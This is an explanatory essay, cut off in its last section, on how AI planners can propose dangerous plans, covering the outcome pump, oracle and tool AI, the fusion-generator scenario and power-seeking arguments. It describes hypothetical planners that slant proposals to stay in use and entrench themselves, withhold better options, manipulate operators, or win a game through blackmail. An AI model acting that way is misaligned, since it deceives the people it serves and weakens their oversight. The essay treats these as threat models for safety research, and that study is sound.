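# Dangerous plans from indifferent search and from planners with their own goals

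## Machines that propose plans and people who choose

A planner is a system that takes a request and produces a plan, which is a sequence of actions, or instructions for them, that someone could carry out. Examples include satellite navigation, a chess program that suggests the next move, and a language model that drafts a strategy for a company. In many uses, the machine only proposes the plan, and a person decides whether to act on it.

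AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, have long discussed this division of labour, mostly with far more capable machines in mind. It is attractive because a machine that only writes plans cannot carry out a bad one, and whoever reads the plan can refuse it.

A machine that proposes plans for people to choose from may still propose a harmful one, for two reasons. The search behind the plan may have no preferences and return something that passes the stated test but ruins something the test left out. Or the planner may have goals of its own and favour plans that serve them. A precaution that works against one of these problems may do little about the other, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

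### The parts of a search-and-select arrangement

Search-and-select is an arrangement in which a machine generates plans and a selector decides which, if any, to carry out. It has four parts:

- the generator, which produces candidate plans. With no scoring, a generator turns out some plans often and others almost never, and this spread is its base distribution;
- the criterion, which is the stated test or score by which the search ranks the candidates;
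- the selector, meaning the person, or the person with tools, who chooses among the proposed plans; and
- execution, when people or other machines carry out the chosen plan.

In a route finder the generator traces roads, the criterion is usually travel time, the driver is the selector and execution is the drive.

The generator and the criterion are often less separate than this list suggests. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation, notes that a route finder does not list every possible route and then score them all. A designer would more likely start from a method such as A* ("A star"), which builds routes piece by piece and chooses which partial route to extend partly by estimating the distance left. Some faster variants guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of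 the shortest possible. The details of the algorithm then determine which of the nearly best routes it returns. A plan can therefore have features that nobody asked for and no score rewarded, because the search could easily find that sort of plan.

### Selection strength in bits

Selection strength is how far a search departs from typical plans to gain a higher score. The usual unit is the bit, and *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains how to calculate it. If p is the probability that an outcome produced without any optimisation would rank at least as high as the actual result, the strength is log₂(1/p) bits.

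Suppose a generator drafts 1,024 plans from its base distribution and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one. One draft in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so this is 10 bits of selection. Keeping the better of two drafts is 1 bit, and keeping the best of about a million is 20. Each further bit doubles the number of drafts needed, so a search that only drafts and discards plans soon becomes impractical. A method that builds good plans directly, as A* does, can go much further.

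The person choosing also does some of the selection. If the search gives a manager the top eight of the 1,024 drafts, the criterion accounts for 7 bits of selection (8 in 1,024 is 1 in 128), and the manager adds at most 3 bits by picking one of the eight. Anything the manager cares about that the criterion leaves out can influence only those 3 bits.

The figure depends on the base distribution. A workable staff rota is extremely rare among random strings of letters but common among the drafts of a language model trained on hospital documents. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes this dependence explicit by assuming a default distribution, which can be read as what would happen without any action or with some default action. The formula also does not account for effort, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post objected, because it leaves out the number of trials.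 Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate an exact value for most real-world problems.

More important for safety, bits measure how strongly a search has selected for its criterion, regardless of how carefully that criterion was chosen.

### One request, two planners

Imagine a hospital that spends $500 million a year. Its finance director types in a request: "cut this hospital's costs by 20%".

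The director first tries an indifferent search, a process that returns plans scoring well on the criterion and has no preference about anything else. The criterion is projected spending for next year, with a target of $400 million. Most of the drafts propose renegotiating supply contracts or trimming the energy bill, and they fall well short. The one draft that reaches the target closes the dialysis unit and ends the transport service that brings frail patients in from outlying villages. Dialysis patients come several times a week for years, so the hospital saves a great deal if they stop coming. The request didn't mention these patients and losing them does not lower the score, so the plan appears at the top of the list. The search has no aim of harming the patients and no reason to hide the closure, which anyone who reads the plan closely can find.

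The director then gives the same request to a planner with its own goals, meaning one that chooses what to propose partly for how it will affect those goals. This planner aims to stay in use and to control more of the hospital. Under its plan, the hospital would pool purchasing with its neighbours and use better rotas to cut spending on agency staff, and no patient would lose treatment. The plan also moves rotas, purchasing and bed allocation onto software that only the planner can run, and offers early retirement to the clerks who know how to do the work by hand. The plan saves money, but two years later the hospital cannot run for a day without the planner. The planner passed over other plans that would have saved as much and left the hospital free to change course. A slant is a systematic tilt of this sort in what a planner proposes, what it omits or how it frames things.

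Now suppose the criterion were complete, counting everything the hospital and its patients care about, weighted in the right proportion. No one knows how to write such a criterion, but the two planners would behave very differently if given one.

The indifferent search would return a good plan or show that no acceptable plan saves 20%. Losing the dialysis patients would now count heavily against the closure, and the search has no goal of its own that would favour it. The search might still make mistakes by predicting a plan's effects badly, but the harm that came from leaving the patients out would be gone.

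The planner with its own goals could understand the complete criterion perfectly and still propose something else. It might leave the best plan off the list, or understate how hard it would be to return to the old software. If several plans were equally good, it could pick the one that served its own goals. The hospital could limit this by scoring the plans itself if it had the necessary facts, but it could not score a plan it never received.

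The harm therefore comes from how the planner arrives at its proposal, which the text of the plan may not reveal. An indifferent search would also return the plan that makes the hospital dependent if that plan were the cheapest and nobody had set a penalty for dependence.

### Reporting a plan and speaking as a means to an end

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar distinction in September 2021, in a long written debate with Yudkowsky. Ngo described an AI that receives a hypothetical scenario and reports the best plan for achieving a certain goal in it. To find a good plan, this AI has to reason about what each step would lead to. Ngo said it still differs from an AI that chooses what to say to achieve its own goals.

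The debate used the word "consequentialist" for a system that steers towards outcomes. On Ngo's definition, a consequentialist has problem-solving skill and uses it to choose actions that achieve goals. The AI that reports on hypothetical scenarios has the skill but does not use it to choose such actions. In the hospital example, the indifferent search answers a question about what would cut costs, and it does not take into account whether the director will accept the answer. The planner with its own goals gives its answer as a step towards achieving them.

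Yudkowsky agreed that Ngo's reporting planner is a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that it would be much safer, for several reasons. One is that a user can give the planner a description of the actual world as its "hypothetical" scenario. The same planner, unchanged, would then return plans for the actual world, with whatever dangers those plans carry. Another is that training may not produce the planner Ngo described. Developers could train a system on hypothetical problems and end up with one whose goals extend beyond them.

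The objection about feeding in the actual world applies to an indifferent search, even if the planner never acquires a goal. The objection about training is that developers might not get an indifferent search in the first place.

Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner between the two kinds, one that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. So the distinction may be one of degree, and a small departure from indifference might matter a lot in a very capable planner.

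### Oracle and tool AI

Two earlier proposals, oracle AI and tool AI, were meant to get useful answers from a machine without the danger of a planner that pursues its own goals.

An oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) start from the worry that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and examine how people might use and control an oracle. They discuss physically isolating the machine ("boxing"), the possibility that it might manipulate the people it talks to, and which questions are safe to ask it. They find considerable challenges even in the narrow case of answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) returned to the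 idea in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, again with potentially dangerous AI in mind.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that this sort of oracle was still an agent, though a trapped one. In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued for tool AI instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. He set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.

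Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. He thought it was a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He conceded that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options poorly and rank the wrong one first.

Boxing an oracle restricts what a planner with its own goals can do, whereas a tool of the kind Karnofsky proposes has no goals of its own.

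Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the tool sounds simpler in English than it would be in code. Karnofsky's sketch relies on four components that nobody has specified: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict the results of actions, one to find a good plan without checking every possibility, and one to explain the plan. Yudkowsky focuses on the last. A machine might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, and no human could verify the claim unaided. The designers might then require that the user understand the plan. The search would now select explanations as well as actions, and its choices would depend on exactly how the designers score an explanation.

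Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from one of his readers. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that the patient will almost certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky did not claim that this particular failure was bound to happen, but it is a serious difficulty for Karnofsky's argument. The report does harm through its effect on the reader, and a badly chosen scoring rule can rate it highly even if the machine has no goal of its own.

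Even a tool that explained itself perfectly would rank plans by a criterion that somebody had to write. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, recounts a conversation in which the researcher John Wentworth said that the difficulty lies in the search for a workable plan and would exist even in a bare list of plans. Yudkowsky's thought experiment of the outcome pump, a mindless device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, raises the same issue. If the machine has no goals of its own, how likely is the best-scoring plan to be harmful, and does that become more likely as the request gets harder?

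## The outcome pump: harm from a search that wants nothing

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the outcome pump as a tiny time machine that resets time until a chosen condition comes true. If the owner chooses "the coin lands heads" and tosses a coin, the pump resets time whenever the coin lands tails, so the owner sees heads. The pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the condition is too improbable, it breaks down before the condition comes true.

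The pump is a very simple indifferent search. Its base distribution is the range of futures that could have followed anyway, and its criterion is the condition the owner enters. Unlike a search-and-select arrangement, it has no selector, so the owner sees only the future that happens and never a list to choose from.

Owners can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset instead of setting a single pass mark. Yudkowsky calls this assignment of probabilities the "future function". If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. For a machine that pays out unpredictable sums of money, he suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The pump resets nearly all of these payouts, but a $100 payout is ten times as likely to survive as a $10 one. If larger sums are more likely still to survive, the owner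 tends to get a large payout without knowing the largest one possible.

### The mother in the burning building

In the story, a fire has trapped the owner's elderly mother in a building. The owner uses a wheelchair and cannot go in, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout for help. The pump does not accept English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The owner holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, uses the software to select the rest of her body, and defines the future function by the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The probability of a reset falls as she gets farther away.

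The gas main under the building then explodes. The blast throws her body high into the air and quickly away from the centre, which scores very well.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the owner presses the button, so the pump should avoid futures that the owner badly regrets. The owner starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them before they can press it.

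Yudkowsky points out that a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. People don't consider plans they would rate as terrible, so "get my mother out of the building" sounds like a much safer request than it is. He compares this with a mistake by some early biologists, who expected that selection in favour of groups with small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibals leave more offspring under those conditions than animals that restrain their breeding. The biologists missed this because they had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

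### How the resets change the odds

The pump's behaviour follows a simple rule. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i on a single run, and rᵢ the probability that the pump resets it. A run produces outcome i and survives with probability pᵢ(1 − rᵢ). If the run does not survive, the pump starts again with the same odds. The final probability of each outcome is therefore its share of the surviving runs:

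P(i) = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

After the resets, an outcome's probability is proportional to its prior probability times its weight, which is the chance that it does not trigger a reset.

Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 90% chance of staying inside, a 9% chance of rescue, a 0.99% chance of a fatal fall from a window and a 0.01% chance of leaving in an explosion. These invented figures show how much the outcome depends on the scoring. The pump always resets futures in which she stays inside. The table compares a pass mark, which counts every exit equally, with a graded score that gives the explosion 10,000 times the weight of the other exits.

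| Outcome | Before any resets | Every exit counts equally | Explosion has 10,000 times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue | 9% | 90% | 8.2% |
| Fatal fall | 0.99% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Explosion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 90.9% |

An ordinary-looking score can produce a factor of 10,000. If every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to survive, an explosion that throws her 40 metres farther than a firefighter would carry her gets that factor. The rescue starts out 900 times as likely as the explosion, so any factor above 900 makes the explosion more likely than the rescue.

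The columns also differ in how many bits of selection they apply. She gets out of the building in one future in ten, so the pass mark applies about 3.3 bits. The explosion has the highest score but happens in only 1 in 10,000 futures, so a pump that selects it applies about 13.3 bits.

### The objection that only improbable wishes are unsafe

Some readers of the essay think it exaggerates the danger. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl people out, so a pump that reruns the future should usually produce a rescue. On this view, only wishes for outcomes that were already unlikely are unsafe. A fire crew can rescue the mother if the owner allows twenty minutes, but something extraordinary has to happen if the owner demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds.

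The pass mark in the table supports this objection, because a pass mark that is fairly easy to meet cannot turn a very rare disaster into a common one. When the pump treats every outcome that meets the condition alike, it multiplies the probability of each by 1 divided by the prior probability of the condition. The mother had a 10% chance of leaving the building, so the multiplier is 10, and the probability of an explosion rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

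The objection fails in the last column. The mother's chance of leaving the building without the pump is still 10%, but the explosion now happens about 91% of the time. The prior probability of the wish therefore can't show on its own whether the wish is safe, because a score that keeps rising with distance can favour the rarest way of fulfilling it. The readers who raised the objection accept that the pump will blow up the building if the function favours that strongly enough. The function in the story depends on distance and has no upper limit.

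A pass mark can also go wrong if good outcomes are rare. In the story nobody is close enough to hear a shout, so suppose the chance of rescue is 1 in 100,000 and the chances of a fall and an explosion are unchanged. The mother still has about a 1% chance of leaving the building somehow, so meeting the condition doesn't take an extremely unlikely event. But because every exit counts equally, she falls to her death about 99% of the time. The risk depends on the proportion of good outcomes among all those that meet the condition. These numbers are invented, so they can't show whether most plans for achieving difficult goals are dangerous, as some researchers claim.

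Even in this case, the pump raises the chance of rescue from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. One reader would use it anyway if there were no other way to reach the mother, because a small chance of a good outcome is better than none. But the chance of an explosion also rises, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the neighbours bear that risk.

Readers also dispute where the prior probabilities come from. The pump reruns physical events rather than drawing on what its owner considers likely. In a fully deterministic world every rerun would be identical, so the pump could only work by exploiting quantum randomness. A few minutes may not be long enough for such tiny variations to bring a fire engine any sooner. Readers disagree about what the pump would find instead. Their suggestions include a speck of heat that starts a chain reaction, a corrupted sensor reading, and a small change in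 a firefighter's brain.

One reader argues that if the base distribution is that strange, the machine is more at fault than the wish. The same applies to a planner. A search that starts from plans people commonly write is more likely to meet a crude criterion in an ordinary way than one that assembles plans from arbitrary physical steps.

### Why the Regret Button fails

The Regret Button fails because of the same rule that produced the explosion. Although the button looks like a safeguard against an opponent, nothing in the pump is trying to stop the owner from pressing it.

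Suppose that the owner could press the button after 99 of every 100 explosions, and in the other would be dead, unconscious or pinned down. The pump resets every future in which the owner presses the button, so the only explosions left are those in which the owner cannot press it. This is why the beam falls on the owner in the story, even though nothing aimed it.

The button reduces the chance of an explosion. In the example with a 10,000-fold weight, assuming the owner would press just as reliably after a fatal fall, the probability of an explosion drops from about 91% to 10%, and the probability of rescue rises to about 90%. But the button also puts the owner in more danger, because the chance that the owner ends up unable to press it rises from about 1% to about 10%.

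The button's protection is also fixed. It removes 99 out of every 100 explosions, but a higher weight on the explosion can cancel that. If the weight is a million instead of 10,000, the explosion's probability goes back up to about 92%, and the owner is incapacitated in all of those futures. It would take a still higher weight to overcome a more reliable button, but the remaining failures would be of the same kind.

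The underlying mistake is to assume that the owner is content if the button hasn't been pressed. The pump responds to the button but cannot detect the regret that the button is supposed to measure.

One reader suggested reversing the arrangement. The owner would ask for a future in which an "I am satisfied" button goes down, and would press it only when the mother was safe. The owner would then not need to define the mother's position or what counts as a rescue. The reader recognised that a twitch or a stroke might also make the owner press the button, and proposed adding a password and medical monitors.

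The same reader proposed limiting how improbable an outcome the pump could produce. The owner would also press the button if a die came up six several times in a row, say, four times. The probability of that is 1 in 1,296, so the pump always has an alternative at least that likely and can never multiply the probability of any other outcome by more than 1,296. But the pump may produce four sixes and leave the mother in the fire.

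### Why patches run out

Yudkowsky imagines an owner who tries to prevent the explosion by giving a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In the version of the example with almost no chance of rescue, this patch removes the explosion and makes the fall more than 99% likely.

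The owner might next make a longer wish, for the mother to be outside the building, but not because the building exploded, the walls crumbled until there was no inside left, or a worker carried out her body after the fire. This wording is modeled on the Open-Source Wish Project, an online attempt to write wishes without loopholes. The project assumes a malicious genie that looks for loopholes on purpose. The pump has no such intent, but its owner faces much the same problem in wording a wish.

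A person writes each patch by imagining a future, judging it to be bad and forbidding the event that leads to it, so the patches cover only futures that somebody has already imagined. A complete list would have to record the owner's verdict on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compares this to building a calculator by entering one sum at a time, where fifteen plus fifteen and fifteen plus sixteen each need their own entry.

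Replacing distance with survival would be a great improvement, but the owner cares about more than survival. The owner would prefer that the mother escape without burns, and that a firefighter lead her out rather than a monster seize her and leave her traumatised. The owner would accept the family dog dying while fetching help, but would prefer that it lived. It is harder to say whether the mother's life is worth the lives of two murderers, or whether the answer changes if she is terminally ill with eighteen months to live.

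A person's judgements about such cases must have a finite description, because a brain is finite. But the description may be very long, and nobody knows in advance which parts of it a particular wish will depend on. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A device that already shared all of its owner's standards would not need a carefully worded wish.

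That conclusion is probably too strong, as one reader's example suggests. A person who wishes for a long life might hesitate between 200 years with a 20% risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% risk. The genie could choose the wrong one and do little harm. Turning the person into a fungal colony would be a far worse mistake, but it is easy to predict that the person wouldn't want that. People's preferences are often clearest about the most serious errors, so a criterion could be good enough to use even if it left many fine questions open. The pump's owner would still face the difficulty of getting even the clear preferences into the future function.

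### What the essay claims about machines and human values

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and his institute had expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He denies that they claimed this and points out that the essay's central example is not an AI. The essay is about how complex human values are. In his larger argument, that complexity affects how much developers would have to get an AI to want, but does not limit what a superintelligence could understand.

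One critic accepts the thought experiment but questions how people have used it. For years, many readers took it to show that specifying what people want is a large part of what makes AI safety difficult. The critic thinks language models have made this problem look easier. In reply, Yudkowsky stands by the narrower point that precise physical conditions, such as distance from a building, do not capture what people want. He adds that even with a perfect device for evaluating outcomes, developers would still have to get an AI to pursue what the device rated highly.

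An understanding of human values matters in an indifferent search only if it affects how the search ranks plans. A language model may correctly predict that the owner wants the mother alive, but if the search ranks plans by distance alone, that prediction won't affect which plan it chooses. Developers could instead rank plans by how much the model expects people to approve of them, although a search for approval can go wrong in other ways.

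### The fusion generator and the question nobody asked

Unlike the pump, a machine that only proposes plans lets its owner reject them, and anyone who saw a gas explosion in a plan would do so. John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, online by August 2020, describes a case in which the person is free to refuse the plan but sees no reason to.

A user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the GPT language models, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, the user shares it online, and soon people all over the world have cheap, clean power. The user never asked whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though GPT-N would have truthfully answered yes. Before long, other people work out how to do this, and anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

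In this story, GPT-N answers the question it receives without lying and has no plan for the bomb. Wentworth uses the case to challenge the idea that an AI is safe if it takes only actions that people can undo. Nobody can withdraw a design once it has spread, and an AI that shared no information would be of little use.

Wentworth also uses it to argue against tool AI, which, like a table saw, relies on its operator for safety. A saw's dangers are obvious, but people would want a powerful AI mainly for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to notice the dangers. He therefore thinks that safety should not depend on each user asking the right questions. Some table saws, for example, stop automatically when the blade touches skin, because a designer considered the danger once on behalf of every user.

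A reader replied that nobody had claimed tools could never cause harm, and that the generator example does not refute the usual argument for tool AI, which is that it would not be working against its users. Wentworth answered with an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until somebody fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever. He considers the original levers a design fault, because pilots were bound to confuse them however careful they were.

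The reader accepted part of this but thought it went too far, because accident rates have fallen over the past few centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and AI systems could help people check for danger as debugging tools help programmers. The reader also thought it may be reasonable to rely on people for some aspects of safety for a while. This reply is persuasive for accidents that people can survive and learn from, but weaker for a design like the generator, where people may not survive the first mistake.

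Another reader saw the scenario as misuse, since the harm comes from people who choose to build bombs. If so, the remedy would be to restrict access to the model and its capabilities. Others noted that bomb-makers also need materials, which a design does not supply. Access limits and the need for materials both reduce the danger in practice, but neither gives the original user a reason to ask about weapons before publishing.

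A further comment suggests how the warning could be missing without any intention to hide the danger. A language model learns to produce text like what people write. Suppose that every simple fusion design could become a bomb, and that 99% of inventors would realise this and keep quiet. Only the 1% who missed the danger would publish. A model that faithfully imitated the published articles would then reproduce the design without a warning.

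### A wrong criterion, an incomplete one and an unasked question

A wrong criterion measures something the user does not want. The pump's owner does not care how far his mother is from the building once she is clear of the fire. Distance and safety increase together for the first few metres, but beyond that a higher score can mean a worse result, and a more powerful search will do more damage. The remedy is to replace the criterion. A person who reads the plan before it is carried out will usually notice this fault, because the plan clearly does not do what they asked for.

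An incomplete criterion measures something the user does want but omits other things that matter. The hospital director in the earlier example did need to reduce spending, but the score left out the dialysis patients. The pump's owner would make a similar mistake by specifying only that the mother be alive and outside in an hour, which allows severe burns and harm to the neighbours. Adding the missing things helps, but nobody can be sure the list is complete. Someone who reads the plan closely may notice the omission if the plan mentions the harmful step.

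In the generator example, the user asked for cheap power and got it. The user presumably also objects to home-made nuclear weapons, but adding that to the request would have helped only if somebody, or the machine itself, had then checked whether the design could become one. Telling the user that it could would have been enough to change their mind. Reading the design more closely might not reveal this, since the instructions describe only a generator. Somebody has to think of the question, or the system has to raise the matter unprompted. One reader of Wentworth's scenario proposes a system that would go ahead only once it was confident that the user understood the implications of the request.

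The same thing happens without any machine. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay recalled a group of young merchants who wanted to revitalise their shopping district. They got public money and spent several years improving the lighting and landscaping and adding a fountain. Their landlords then raised the rents, and the merchants had to move out. The reader thought this was predictable in hindsight but, like the merchants, had not predicted it.

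## Are most plans that achieve hard goals dangerous?

The odds in the outcome pump example were invented, but some researchers claim that few plans that would achieve a hard enough goal are safe. If they are right, a machine that only proposes plans would mostly propose dangerous ones, even if it had no goals of its own.

### A plan drawn at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines someone drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. The person knows only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as a fast-running simulation of a whole human brain, and presses a button to carry it out. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), thinks this would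 very probably kill everyone.

His case rests on four premises:

- A goal this hard usually takes so much new knowledge and technology that whoever achieves it could do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
- People are both a resource and a threat. A plan could use their bodies, food, water and air for something else, and they might build a rival AI.
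- Current methods are on course to produce AI systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the work of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

Bensinger claims that the vast majority of successful plans are deadly, not that all of them are. He concedes in a footnote that neither a random draw nor a brilliant civilisation approximates machine learning well. He argues that people are optimistic about plans because the ones they know are weak or come from human minds, and that a powerful AI's plans would have neither safeguard.

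He told one reader that he prefers to locate the danger in the plans because people who think of a program as the danger may treat it like a lion and assume that a cage is enough. But a dangerous plan does damage whoever carries it out, so turning a machine that acts into one that recommends may not help much.

### The list of cancer cures

Raemon's conversation with Wentworth, which Raemon partly fictionalised, reaches a similar conclusion. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the workable plans acquire resources, and that most of those do it in ways that are bad for people. A process that steers towards a goal takes few bits to describe, he reasons, but human values take a great many, so far more plans would contain the steering alone than both.

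Raemon suggests that an optimistic researcher would simply read an oracle's plans and reject the bad ones. The researcher might not recognise all the bad ones, and Wentworth thinks the researcher might also have to read a huge number of plans before finding a good one, because most possible plans fail, most that work involve seeking power, and most ways of seeking power conflict with human values. He thinks people instead imagine that the oracle will offer 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable. Raemon adds that training the oracle to give reasonable-looking plans might make things worse, by favouring plans that only look safe.

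### Why a plan might gather resources

The premise about resources draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar strategies. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on LessWrong, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could guess that technologically advanced aliens had built it, even without knowing what it was for, because such a machine would be useful for many purposes.

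In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that things such as power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue them. The usual argument for catastrophe depends on the third and much stronger claim, that these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

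This example is reassuring only about planners that care about something besides the task. An indifferent search avoids harmful plans only if its criterion counts harm against them. If it ranks plans only by their chance of success, even a tiny gain from robbing the bank moves a plan up the list. But the ranking still depends on how much taking more resources would help. Another laboratory might help cure cancer, while an attempt to seize every power station on Earth might provoke so much resistance that a cure became less likely.

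The AI safety researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues proved a formal result about power in 2021. They define it roughly as how well an agent could do from its present state, averaged over the goals it might have. As Thorstad sets it out, the definition is:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V\* is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count, and E averages over the possible rewards. Suppose one state leaves open at least the same range of futures as another, ignoring how they are labeled. Then, by the theorem, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

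Suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms. If different rewards are assigned at random to these three outcomes, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on therefore leads to the best outcome in two cases out of three.

Thorstad objects that this depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose the machine, instead of shutting down, could enter a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states in which it counts sheep. Ten of the twelve outcomes would then be in Dreamland, and the same reasoning would favour going there. A sophisticated machine might see that all ten were much the same and value them alike, but then we could infer little from the number of states about what the machine would do.

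In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. Thorstad reports that, on this analysis, such agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. So there is some formal support for the claim that agents keep their options open, but much less for the claim that this would lead to catastrophe.

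### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky prompted Raemon's dialogue, tested its argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. In order, his ladder consists of:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster;
- writing a Shakespeare-level poem;
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics;
- founding a billion-dollar company;
- curing cancer;
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company;
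- taking over the USA;
- solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue what people intend; and
- taking over the galaxy.

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure each time, so whether it works must depend on something it doesn't mention. Where in this series of goals does it start to hold, and why would curing cancer be past that point?

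One reader suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while building a large company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought that building a company that had to beat established competitors with a real product would be past it, because a system able to outwit competitors is close to one that could outwit people in general.

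Of the two factors, isolation seems to matter more. A chess engine can select very strongly among possible moves, but it can only return moves, and no sequence of moves on a board hurts anyone. Searching for a way to win at chess stops being safe if the search can propose any action in the world. One reader imagined an oracle looking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It tells the user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose.

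Ngo agreed that systems with more agency, meaning more capacity to pursue goals in the world, would do such tasks better. But he thought a system could do them very well without it, so selecting for good performance need not produce a dangerous agent. He was interested in the first AI able to do each task. He hoped the first one to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, because evolution shaped humans strongly for agency and machines might surpass them at intellectual work with far less of it. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and agency are too closely linked for this to happen.

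The ladder therefore shows that "hard" is too vague a description of the tasks that worry Wentworth and Bensinger, though it doesn't refute either of them. A hard goal is more worrying when plans for it can include almost any action and few ordinary plans would work.

### Plans that consist of running a program

One reader accepted that a random successful plan would probably be disastrous, but mainly because such a plan would have people run a dubious program and follow its instructions. The program would start an extremely intelligent AI, which would carry out the rest of the plan. The reader expected this AI to take over the world, but not necessarily to kill everyone. The argument therefore looked circular to the reader, because it already assumed a dangerous AI. The reader also doubted that such strange short programs offer much insight into how AI will develop in practice.

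Bensinger replied that the program only adds a step to the explanation. A plan might cause the disaster directly, or it might involve building an AI that builds another AI that causes it. Either way, he argued, most short plans that succeed at hard enough tasks would be deadly.

The extra step does affect where the harm comes from. A plan's length depends on how many instructions it contains, not on how much work they lead to. A research programme that people follow step by step might fill thousands of pages, while a program that learns for itself how to reach the goal might fit on a few. A draw that favours shorter plans would therefore be more likely to pick one that hands the task to a new AI than one that explains how to do it.

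A search that has no goals of its own may produce a program that does. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a language model that answers questions as well as it can but has no motive to gather resources, because gathering them was never its best option during training. Such a model might still return a program that plans and pursues its own goals once somebody runs it.

### Turner's reply and the alignment tax

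Zack Davis had called instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans rather than about AI psychology. Turner (2026) answers both Davis and Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, without arguing that advanced AI is safe. By "AI psychology" he means anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search method.

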